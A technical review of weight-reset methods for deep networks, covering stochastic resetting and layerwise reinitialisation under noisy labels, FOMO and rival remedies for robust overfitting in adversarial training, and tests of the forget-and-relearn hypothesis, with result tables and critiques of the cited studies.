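The evidence that resets help on Tiny ImageNet is stronger than the evidence for how much they help. Zaidi and colleagues again tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ordinary training only. If they tuned on correct labels, the weight decay was probably too weak for noisy ones, which would have hurt ordinary training most. On the CIFAR data sets they tuned every method separately, and resets still did better.

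Layerwise reinitialisation beat shrink and perturb on noisy labels, although shrink and perturb did better on clean data without regularisation. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that networks learn mislabelled images later and in deeper layers, which layerwise reinitialisation resets more often, while shrink and perturb treats all layers alike. They did not test this explanation directly.

Zaidi and colleagues tuned the number of epochs for ordinary training, and the gap to the reset methods remained. This suggests that the gap was not simply due to ordinary training running too long and memorising the wrong labels.

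### Returning to a checkpoint at random

Stochastic resetting, the method of Bae and colleagues, replaces the ordinary gradient step with

θ ← θ_c, with probability r

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), otherwise

where θ_c is a checkpoint saved earlier in the same run and L is the loss on a small batch. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train normally, and keep a copy of the weights with the lowest validation loss so far.
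2. When that loss has not improved for a set number of steps (1,000 or 5,000 in the experiments), make the copy the checkpoint.
3. From then on, return to the checkpoint with probability r at every step.
4. Whenever the validation loss reaches a new minimum, move the checkpoint there.

With r = 0.001 and batches of 256, returns happen on average about every five epochs of CIFAR-10. The network has only about a 0.7% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of going 5,000 steps without a return, so it rarely has time to memorise many wrong labels.

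Bae and colleagues explain the need for this by splitting the gradient into two parts. If a share τ of the labels is wrong, the average gradient over the training set is

∇L = (1 − τ)g_correct + τg_wrong

where g_correct and g_wrong are the average gradients on correctly and wrongly labelled examples. They call the contribution of the wrong labels the latent gradient bias. In their networks, the two parts were almost at right angles, so fitting wrong labels neither helped nor directly opposed fitting the correct ones.

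Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong and that both average gradients have length 1 early in training. The correct-label and wrong-label parts of the combined gradient then have lengths 0.6 and 0.4, and the combined gradient points 56 degrees away from the wrong-label direction. Once the network has fitted most of the correct labels, the length of g_correct might shrink to 0.25. Its part then has length 0.15, and the combined gradient points 21 degrees away from the wrong-label direction, so training now consists mostly of memorising errors. Bae and colleagues measured this drift towards the wrong-label direction in a small convolutional network, where it grew stronger as training went on and as the share of wrong labels rose. The right angle between the two average gradients depends on batch normalisation, since it disappeared when they removed those layers.

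Returning to the checkpoint does not correct the gradient. It only stops the error from accumulating over a long run.

### The analogy with random search

To work out when random returns help, Bae and colleagues use the example of a searcher on a line who starts at zero, moves partly at random and drifts toward a target at distance L with speed v. D measures the strength of the random movement. If the searcher returns to the start at an average rate of γ, the mean time to reach the target is

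T(γ) = (1/γ) × [exp((L/2D)(√(v² + 4Dγ) − v)) − 1]

Without returns, the mean time is L/v. With L = 1 and D = 1, the formula gives these times:

| Drift toward the target, v | No returns | Return rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Returning a randomly moving searcher to its starting point helps when its drift towards the target is weak, because the returns cut short long excursions in the wrong direction. When the drift is strong, they only interrupt progress. Returns at a suitable rate help when Lv/2D is below 1, where L is the starting distance to the target, v is the drift speed and D is the diffusion coefficient.

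In training, smaller batches make the gradient noisier, which corresponds to a larger D. More wrong labels weaken the pull toward a good solution, which corresponds to a smaller v. The analogy therefore predicts that returns help more when batches are smaller or more labels are wrong. Bae and colleagues confirmed both predictions with a small convolutional network on ciFAIR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 without near-duplicates between the training and test images.

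The analogy between training and searching for a target has limits, some of which Bae and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula describes the time to reach a target in one dimension, while their experiments measure accuracy in a network with millions of weights. A searcher also recognises the target on arrival, whereas training relies on validation loss to identify good weights. The method makes many short attempts, each starting from the best weights so far, and keeps the weights that do best on the validation set. In the ciFAIR-10 experiments that validation set was also the test set, which biases the results in favour of a method that makes more attempts.

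### What the returns gained

In the main experiments, Bae and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 50,000 steps with r = 0.001. They randomly changed a share of the labels to a different class, and chose the weights using validation data that also contained wrong labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, no returns | CIFAR-10, returns | CIFAR-100, no returns | CIFAR-100, returns |
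|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| 40% | 80.8 | 86.3 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| 60% | 72.9 | 79.5 | 32.9 | 44.1 |

All the gains are much larger than the variation between runs, except on CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, where accuracy without returns varied by 5.6 points.

Resets gave similar gains when the wrong labels came from human mistakes. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.7% on a version of CIFAR-10 in which crowd workers had mislabelled about 40% of the images, and from 46.7% to 56.0% on a similar version of CIFAR-100. On that version of CIFAR-100, a small vision transformer gained 4.2 points when trained from random weights and 4.8 when pre-trained. On ANIMAL-10N, a set of web photographs of easily confused animals in which about 8% of the labels are wrong, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.1%.

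Returns reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.0% to 69.3% when 10% of the labels were wrong and the errors followed a fixed pattern of confusion between classes. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong, returns helped in this setting too.

Part of the gain in the ResNet-34 experiments may come from the learning rate, which followed a cosine decay over the whole run and did not restart when the weights returned to the checkpoint. A network could therefore go back to weights reached at a high learning rate and continue training at a lower one, which often improves accuracy by itself. A fair control would return to the checkpoint once and then continue training at the lower learning rate. The ciFAIR-10 experiments kept the learning rate constant and still showed a benefit, so the schedule cannot explain all of the gain from resets.

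### A checkpoint or fresh weights?

Reinitialising the upper layers erases everything they have learned, early or late. Resetting to a checkpoint keeps any wrong labels the network memorised before the save, so the checkpoint's timing matters. Bae and colleagues found that fixed checkpoints from before the point of lowest validation loss were only slightly worse than a checkpoint from that point, while later ones were much worse. Adding random noise to the checkpoint also reduced the benefit.

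In the small network, returning only the final fully connected layers worked better than returning all layers, while returning only the convolutional layers gave no improvement. This supports the suggestion that upper layers memorise more. In the ResNet-34, however, returning only the upper part worked worse than a full return. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it scored 83.7%, compared with 86.3% for the full return.

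No experiment compares restarting from a checkpoint with restarting from fresh weights on the same wrongly labelled data. The nearest comparison of different restarts, *First-Passage Approach to Optimizing Perturbations for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2025), used correct labels. It measured how long a ResNet-18 took to reach 72% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Of the 1,000 networks trained in the normal way, many levelled off just below 72% after 20 to 30 epochs.

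Replacing all the weights every 20 epochs reached the target about three times as fast as ordinary training. A full restart keeps nothing from earlier training, so it helps only through luck in the new starting weights. If 40% of starts reach the target within 20 epochs, a run needs 2.5 attempts on average. Resetting the smallest 30% of the weights could speed up training about eight times, and shrink and perturb about 16 times in theory and 21 times in measurements. Networks passed the target about three epochs after a single shrink and perturb, whether they had trained for 10 epochs or 100 beforehand.

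Keeping part of the old network saves time here, but 72% is a low accuracy target for CIFAR-10, and reaching it quickly is weak evidence of final accuracy. With noisy labels, a partial reset can also keep memorised errors.

### Do resets beat early stopping?

Early stopping is the obvious alternative to resets, since it ends training before the network fits the wrong labels. Stochastic resetting with r = 1 is early stopping, because the network never leaves the checkpoint. With r = 0 the network trains on without returning to the checkpoint, but choosing the weights that do best on validation data gives almost the same result as early stopping. The gains in the table above are therefore gains over early stopping. Zaidi and colleagues' baseline also stopped early, so in both sets of experiments resets beat the best point of an ordinary run.

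Early stopping may not help large networks much. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks became less accurate on cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper ones reached their best test accuracy only after they had fitted every car, and training for up to 1,500 epochs did little damage.

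The result held with augmentation and a cosine schedule, and with random labels on up to 80% of the images. It also broadly held when cats and dogs had the random labels instead of cars, although without augmentation some architectures then lost a little accuracy late in training.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also proved that early stopping can be useless in a simpler model. Their kernel model predicts a new example's label by comparing it with all the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity. One part of this measure, of strength μ₁, can learn a rule shared by all examples, and another, of strength μ⋆, lets the model fit individual labels. If a share ε of the labels is random, stopping early helps only when

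μ₁/μ⋆ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

Below the threshold, test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label, including the random ones, so early stopping does not help. The threshold is 1.03 with 10% random labels and 0.55 with 40%, so early stopping helps a wider range of models as noise grows. The proof does not cover networks that learn their own features, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open why large networks behave in a similar way.

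They did not test resets, but their result affects how to read the earlier experiments. If accuracy does not fall as a large network memorises wrong labels, returning the weights to an earlier point in training should help little. A reset that leads to a different solution could still help, because test accuracy can be stable but low. Bae and colleagues did see harm late in training, but they chose weights by validation loss, which can rise while accuracy stays level if the network grows more confident in its mistakes. Their tasks also had ten or 100 classes instead of two.

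### Methods built for noisy labels

Bae and colleagues combined random returns with four established methods. Generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy change the loss so that a label has less influence when the network gives it a very low probability. Early-learning regularisation pulls predictions toward those the network made earlier in training. SOP+ gives each training image extra adjustable numbers that can absorb an error in its label. The last two methods have settings that need tuning, so Bae and colleagues ran each with its published settings and with much weaker ones.

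The table gives test accuracy with 40% wrong labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no returns | CIFAR-10, returns | CIFAR-100, no returns | CIFAR-100, returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 80.8 | 86.3 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 85.3 | 87.1 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.6 | 87.9 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| Early-learning regularisation, weak settings | 88.8 | 88.9 | 55.1 | 64.1 |
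| Early-learning regularisation, published settings | 90.2 | 90.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| SOP+, weak settings | 89.9 | 89.9 | 59.4 | 65.7 |
| SOP+, published settings | 94.8 | 94.8 | 76.8 | 76.8 |

Returns added nothing to the two strongest methods at their published settings. On CIFAR-100, SOP+ alone scored about 20 points higher than ordinary training with returns. Returns are therefore a poor substitute for a well-tuned method designed for noisy labels. However, they recovered 6 to 9 points on CIFAR-100 when the settings were wrong. This is useful because the best settings vary with the data and network, and finding them takes many training runs.

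Returns also did not help networks trained with mean absolute error, another loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. These networks learned so slowly that their validation loss rarely levelled off in time to provide a useful checkpoint.

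## Do resets prevent overfitting in adversarial training?

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist inputs altered to make it err. Its overfitting is unusually harmful because, after a certain point, further training makes the network less accurate on altered test images. Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, nearly removed this decline with a method called FOMO. It resets a few random weights every five epochs, keeps a running average of the network's weights, and trains the network to agree with that average. The resets alone produced just over a third of FOMO's gain at the end of training and did not beat early stopping.

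### Training on the worst case

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can change a network's prediction, because many small changes add up. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255, or about 0.03, in whichever direction lowers the score can reduce it by almost 1.

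Adversarial training finds such alterations and trains on them. It solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label, δ the alteration and θ the weights. The limit ε on the change to each number in the image is usually 8/255. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause, and training adjusts the weights to minimise that loss.

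Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins with a random alteration and repeats this step:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The gradient describes how the loss changes with the image instead of the weights. Each step moves every number in the image by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping keeps the total change within ±ε. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a change of 7/255 would grow to 9/255, so clipping reduces it to 8/255. Adversarial training commonly uses ten steps per batch, which takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

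Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. PGD-20 is the projected gradient descent attack with 20 steps. Some networks resist it only because their gradients have become a poor guide to harmful alterations, so researchers also use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two follow gradients and adjust their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction, and one uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four, so scores are lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

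### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% while performance on the training images kept improving. They named this robust overfitting and observed it on all four data sets they tried.

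| Data set | Limit ε | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

This decline had distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES is a variant that trains on clean images and penalises differences between its predictions for the clean and altered versions. Its reported 56.6% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images came from an early checkpoint, which made it look like a clear advance. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping did about as well as TRADES at its best.

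Early stopping also works with a small validation set. A ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy with 1,000 held-out images to choose the stopping point, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. None of the standard regularisers matched this when training ran to the end. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, gave 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%, and the best L2 penalty gave 44.8%. Combining these with early stopping added little. Only extra data clearly helped, with 500,000 unlabelled images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, raising the early-stopped score to 59.8%.

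Larger networks had higher robust accuracy but still lost much of it late in training. The fair baseline for a reset scheme is therefore a network trained with early stopping, as it is with clean labels.

### Does memorising labels cause the decline?

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the labels themselves cause the overfitting. If a photograph of a cat looks a little like a dog, some alterations within the limit may make it look equally like both, but the network is still trained to classify every altered version as "cat" with complete confidence. It can do this only by memorising the photograph, as it would if the label were wrong.

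Dong and colleagues first tested whether networks can memorise altered images. With completely random labels, TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on both clean and altered training images. Plain adversarial training on the same labels failed to converge because its gradients were unstable, but it succeeded when training began with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on altered ones.

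They then gave two pieces of evidence that memorised labels cause robust overfitting. First, the decline disappeared when they allowed only small alterations, which rarely make an image ambiguous. Second, the losses of two independently trained networks on the training images had a rank correlation of 0.85, so an image's difficulty seems to come from the image rather than the network. But this correlation would also appear if the hard images were merely rare or unclear, so it does not show that learning them harms the network.

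Their remedy, temporal ensembling, gives stronger support. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it, so a hard image gets a softer target than an easy one. This raised final accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 41.8% to 49.6%, while softening all labels by the same amount gave only 44.4%.

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* that when robust overfitting began, the network suddenly became highly confident about many altered training images. It also became confident about the clean versions, which it had never trained on. They called this over-memorisation and tested its effect by dropping images from training once the loss on their clean version fell below a threshold.

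On CIFAR-10, dropping these images raised final accuracy under PGD-20 from 45.2% to 52.5% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 42.7% to 32.9%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the dropped images contained useful information. The loss threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of only 0.22 for the correct class, so the rule excluded many images about which the network was far from certain. Applying random distortions to the same images instead of dropping them improved both scores by about two points.

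In training without adversarial attacks, the network barely forgot the over-memorised images after it stopped training on them, with their loss rising by only about 0.01. Leaving an example out of later training therefore does little to remove what the network has memorised about it, which is a reason to change the weights instead.

Memorisation also helps less in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where Feldman and Zhang had found that memorising unusual images raises test accuracy. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tracked a network's accuracy on the test images that depend on highly memorised training images, meaning the roughly 40% of CIFAR-100 training images with a memorisation score above 0.15. During adversarial training, clean accuracy on those test images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy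 stayed near 10%.

Training on the unusual images even lowered accuracy on typical ones. A ResNet-18 trained without them scored 92% on clean typical test images and 52% on altered ones, while one trained with all of them scored 85% and 44%. Xu and colleagues did not see this drop in ordinary training. They suspect it comes from unusual images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple, because a network that learns the plate's features becomes worse at telling plates from apples.

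### Other explanations of the decline

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network loses features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but on a photograph of a car they also raise the score for "truck", which increases the loss. Early in training, this increase is small compared with the benefit. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels, and it then has less evidence for classifying the image when an attack hides the other features.

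To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each last-layer feature contributed to each class's score on altered images, and how similar these contributions were between classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and then fell. When they trained the network to match the outputs of another network, which gives softer targets, both robust accuracy and the similarity fell much less.

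Wei and colleagues' theory also predicts more overfitting with larger alterations, so the disappearance of the decline under small alterations is consistent with both their theory and label memorisation. The two explanations are also compatible, since Wei and colleagues expect the network to memorise training images while it discards shared features. If memorised labels are the problem, a reset only needs to erase them, but a network that has lost shared features must also relearn those features.

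*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises the same loss that training minimises. In the alternative, the attack maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while training still minimises the usual loss. Robust overfitting disappeared in experiments with this version, which involves no resets.

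Researchers have not settled on one cause of overfitting in adversarial training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists memorisation and sharp loss landscapes, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, as key factors. It describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

### How FOMO works

FOMO trains for 200 epochs. The learning rate starts at 0.1, and the standard schedule cuts it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The method proceeds as follows:

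1. Train adversarially as usual until epoch 105, shortly after the first cut, when robust overfitting normally begins.
2. Every five epochs from then on, blend the current weights θ into a second network, the stable copy, whose weights are φ. The update is φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ.
3. Pick 3.5% of the weights in the last two of the network's four blocks at random, and give them fresh random values.
4. Train for five more epochs on the usual adversarial loss plus a consistency loss. This second loss adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions on the clean image to the divergence between their predictions on the altered one.
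5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end, and use the stable copy for predictions.

The resets apply only to the network in training, so the stable copy never loses accuracy abruptly. The consistency loss is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is an average of earlier versions of the network.

Each reset changes roughly 370,000 weights, or 3.5% of the 10.5 million in the last two blocks of a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million in total. But there are about 20 resets, and if each uses a new random set, only about half of the weights in those blocks (0.965²⁰ = 0.49) are never reset. Later-layer forgetting instead replaces all the upper layers at every stage.

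The averaging in step 2 probably runs much more often than in the published algorithm, which updates the stable copy only once every five epochs. At that frequency, the twenty updates at a rate of 0.001 would replace just 2% of the copy's weight values, leaving it almost the same as the network at epoch 105 and little more than an early-stopped checkpoint. But in one version without the consistency loss, the stable copy's accuracy fell by 2.6 points after its peak, which would not happen if the copy were nearly frozen.

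### What each part contributes

On CIFAR-10, FOMO raised the final accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 44.44% to 56.46% under PGD-20 and from 42.60% to 51.28% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy on the training images fell from 92% to 69%, and the gap between training and test robust accuracy narrowed from 47.6 points to 12.5. Final accuracy on clean test images fell from 84.0% to 82.5%.

The gains extended to other settings. The final PGD-20 score of a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, rose by 11.1 points, and the ResNet-18's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack rose from 20.2% to 27.5%.

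The lower training accuracy is consistent with FOMO limiting memorisation, but any strong regulariser would also lower it. Ramkumar and colleagues did not check whether the images the network stopped fitting were the hard or unusual ones. They acknowledge that the cause of robust overfitting is not fully understood.

The parts were added one at a time to separate their effects. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

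| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 52.32 | 44.44 | 47.72 | 42.60 |
| With resets | 52.32 | 48.86 | 47.72 | 44.63 |
| With resets and averaging | 55.41 | 52.80 | 50.89 | 49.30 |
| With resets, averaging and consistency loss | 56.68 | 56.46 | 51.37 | 51.28 |

Under PGD-20, the resets added 4.42 points to final accuracy, averaging added 3.94 and the consistency loss added 3.66. Under AutoAttack, the resets added only 2.03 points of the 8.68-point total gain, while averaging added 4.67.

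The best checkpoint scored exactly the same with and without resets under both attacks. Robust accuracy probably peaked before the first reset and never surpassed that peak afterwards, so the two runs shared their best checkpoint. Without averaging, resets slowed the decline in robust accuracy, but the network still ended 3.46 points below what early stopping would have given.

Resets may still help when combined with weight averaging. Ramkumar and colleagues also tested averaging without resets, which reached 49.92% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 43.82% at the end of training. At the end, averaging alone gained 1.22 points over plain adversarial training and resets alone gained 2.03, but the two together gained 6.70. A plausible reason is that a running average of overfitted networks is itself overfitted, and resets limit how far each network in the average overfits.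 The benefit was smaller at the best checkpoint, where adding resets to averaging raised accuracy from 49.92% to 50.89%.

The table does not include averaging with the consistency loss but no resets, so its last row cannot show whether resets still matter once the network is learning from its own average. The order in which the parts were added also matters, because an earlier part gets credit for any gain that a later part could have produced alone. Temporal ensembling suggests that this overlap is large. It also trains the network to agree with its past predictions, and without resets it lost only about one point between its best checkpoint and the end of training.

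### Which layers to reset, and how many weights

To choose which layers to reset, Ramkumar and colleagues reset half the weights in one block at a time. Resetting the early blocks lowered robust test accuracy and did little to stop the network from fitting the training images. Resetting the third or fourth block reduced both training accuracy and overfitting. They explain this by the common view that later layers memorise more. Later blocks also contain far more weights, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a block's position from that of its size.

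Research on where robustness resides in a network gives another reason to spare the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided trained ResNet and VGG networks into six parts, gave some parts fresh random weights and retrained only those, with the rest frozen. They did this in both directions:

- They retrained parts of an ordinary network on altered images. It became robust when these included the early layers, but not when they were only the late ones.
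- They retrained parts of an adversarially trained network on clean images. Replacing just the first two parts removed its robustness, with little effect on clean accuracy.

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from the first seven layers. On ImageNet the middle layers mattered as well.

These experiments show which layers a network needs to resist attacks, but not which layers memorise. Resetting the early layers could lower robust accuracy because the network has to relearn what it most needs to resist attacks, even if those layers had also memorised a lot. The experiments do support resetting the late blocks as the safer choice.

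As in ordinary training, larger resets need longer relearning. Ramkumar and colleagues tried resetting 3%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights, with relearning phases of one to 25 epochs. A small share with a short phase worked well, while large shares with short phases made training difficult. Only 95 epochs remain after epoch 105, so a 25-epoch phase allows fewer than four full rounds. For the larger WideResNet, they reset 5% of the weights instead of 3.5%, reasoning that it has more capacity to memorise.

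The resets add little training time. On one graphics card, an epoch of FOMO took 137.1 seconds, compared with 132.6 for plain adversarial training. Over 200 epochs, the difference adds about 15 minutes to a run of more than seven hours.

### Rival remedies

Several methods prevent most of the decline without resets. The table shows the accuracy under AutoAttack that Ramkumar and colleagues reported for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

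| Method | Best | Final | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.72 | 42.60 | 132.6 |
| Weight averaging | 49.92 | 43.82 | 133.1 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.11 | 49.14 | Not reported |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.87 | 49.74 | 290.8 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.34 | 49.64 | 143.8 |
| FOMO | 51.37 | 51.28 | 137.1 |

Adversarial weight perturbation alters both the image and the weights to raise the loss. It shifts the weights slightly before each update, then trains the network to do well despite the shift. This favours weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly.

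*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines distillation with weight averaging. The network learns from two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained normally, and averages its own weights late in training. The teachers must be trained first, so the method takes about twice as long as FOMO, but it ended with higher clean accuracy (84.4% against 82.5%).

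FOMO had the highest robust accuracy in this comparison. It beat weight averaging by 7.46 points at the end of training, but by only 1.45 points with early stopping, when both used their best checkpoint. It beat adversarial weight perturbation by 1.03 points at the best checkpoint. The scores average three runs, but Ramkumar and colleagues do not report how much the runs differed.

Their baseline is credible. Under AutoAttack, plain adversarial training scored 47.7% at its best and 42.6% at the end, and two other groups, Dong and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, came within one point of these figures. The scores for the rival methods are less certain. Dong and colleagues measured 50.42% for the best checkpoint of distillation with weight averaging and 50.59% for temporal ensembling, each about half a point above the score in the table. These differences are as large as some of the gaps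 between the rival methods.

### Returning to averaged weights after a collapse

Faster versions of adversarial training use a single-step attack. They can fail more suddenly, through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero within an epoch. The network still resists the single-step attack used in training, so the training loss does not show the drop.

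In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved both the weights and their running average every 100 batches during such a collapse. Within one interval, the network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while the averaged network stayed at 44–46%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. About 70% of the robustness disappeared along this line, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so it gives gradient descent almost no signal to undo the drift.

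Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever accuracy on held-out data falls more than eight points below its previous best. Like the method in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, this adds no new randomness. On CIFAR-10, the underlying single-step method collapsed in two of four runs without the rule and in none of four with it. The runs with the rule had a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack. The rule took effect in only one of them, where it replaced the weights three times.

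Pan ran several controls to test how the rescue works. Returning the weights to the average at a fixed epoch, chosen to suit that run, also rescued it, with a score of 49.99%. Changing the loss at the moment of detection without replacing the weights failed, and the run ended at 7.05%. Pulling the weights toward the average continuously also failed when the pull was strong. The rescue was very sensitive to timing. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the rule acted one epoch later, when the average had already started to deteriorate, and the run ended at 7.94%.

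The rule also failed for the simplest single-step method, whose average drifts along with the weights. Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods under identical conditions, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and no extra data. Most use faster attacks, and none resets weights. Every run lasted 100 epochs, and the final network was the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Plain adversarial training with a multi-step attack reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, and weight averaging raised it to 50.49%, the benchmark's highest CIFAR-10 score. The best single-step method reached 50.10% in less than half the time.

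Averaging gained 6.2 points in the benchmark but only 2.2 at the best checkpoint in Ramkumar and colleagues' comparison. Plain adversarial training also scored 3.4 points lower in the benchmark than in their comparison, probably because the benchmark used a different learning-rate schedule and much softer labels. These differences are larger than FOMO's lead over averaging, so we can't tell which method is better from FOMO's 51.37% and the benchmark's 50.49%. A fair test would run FOMO inside the benchmark.

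Progress since 2021 has been slow for networks of this size trained without extra data. Temporal ensembling reached 50.59% that year, about the same as the best scores in the 2026 benchmark. Public leaderboards also rank methods by AutoAttack, but Pan and Yao point out that the leading entries use different, often more powerful architectures and hundreds of millions of generated training images, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the training method.

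## Do resets erase memorised examples before general knowledge?

Several of the schemes described so far, including FOMO, reset the upper layers but not the lower ones, because their designers expect the upper layers to hold most of what a network has memorised. Zhou and colleagues built a general explanation of resets on this idea and tested parts of it. They found that disturbing a network's weights reduces its accuracy more on difficult and mislabelled examples than on easy ones. But in their later experiments, the gain from resetting came from the lower layers, which improved when they trained under changing upper layers. Other studies have found memorised content throughout the network, so resetting the upper layers probably leaves much of it in place.

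### The forget-and-relearn hypothesis

Under this hypothesis, each reset makes the network forget some of what it has learned, and the next stage of training rebuilds it around new random values. Features that help under every new set of values grow stronger with each cycle. If resets also damage unwanted information more than useful information, repeated cycles push the network toward general features.

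Suppose a network recognises ten photographs of a flower by petal shape, and one of them also by a scratch on the lens. After a reset, using petal shape lowers the loss on all ten photographs, while using the scratch lowers it on only one, so gradient descent relearns petal shape faster.

The hypothesis applies only to resets that meet Zhou and colleagues' two conditions for forgetting. The reset must lower training accuracy, and the network must keep some information about the training data. Formally, the second condition requires the changed network and the data to have mutual information above zero, where mutual information measures how much can be learned about one from the other. In practice, it is enough for accuracy to stay above chance.

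Guessing among 102 kinds of flower gives about 1% accuracy. A reset that lowers training accuracy from 100% to 40% meets both conditions. Replacing all the weights lowers it to about 1%, which fails the second condition.

Shrinking the weights without adding noise can leave every prediction unchanged while raising the loss. In that case it fails the first condition, but a definition based on loss instead of accuracy would include it.

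### Which examples does a network lose first?

To test whether resets are selective, Zhou and colleagues copied a network at every training step, changed some of the copy's weights, and measured the copy's accuracy on two groups of training examples. The original network kept training without these changes. They began with a small fully connected network and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One method gave a random subset of the weights new random values. The other set the smallest weights to zero and returned the rest to their initial values.

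In one version of the test, the difficult group was the 10% of each batch with the smallest output margins. Another version compared the 10% of images given random labels with the correctly labelled ones. Both disturbances lowered accuracy more on the difficult or mislabelled group, even when the network had fitted both groups perfectly before being disturbed.

On CIFAR-10, giving half the weights new random values produced the same pattern in a four-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18. Zeroing the small weights and returning the others to their starting values left both groups of examples near chance, so there was little difference between them. Returning the remaining weights to their epoch 3 values instead gave higher accuracy in both groups, with a much larger gain for the easy examples.

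For ImageNet, they disturbed a fully trained ResNet-50 and used only training images that it had classified correctly, so both groups started at 100%. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Disturbance | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| New random values for 20% of the weights | 45.6 | 17.9 |
| Smallest 20% set to zero | 100 | 90.3 |
| Smallest 30% set to zero | 99.7 | 80.1 |
| Smallest 40% set to zero | 97.9 | 65.5 |
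| Smallest 50% set to zero | 89.8 | 47.3 |

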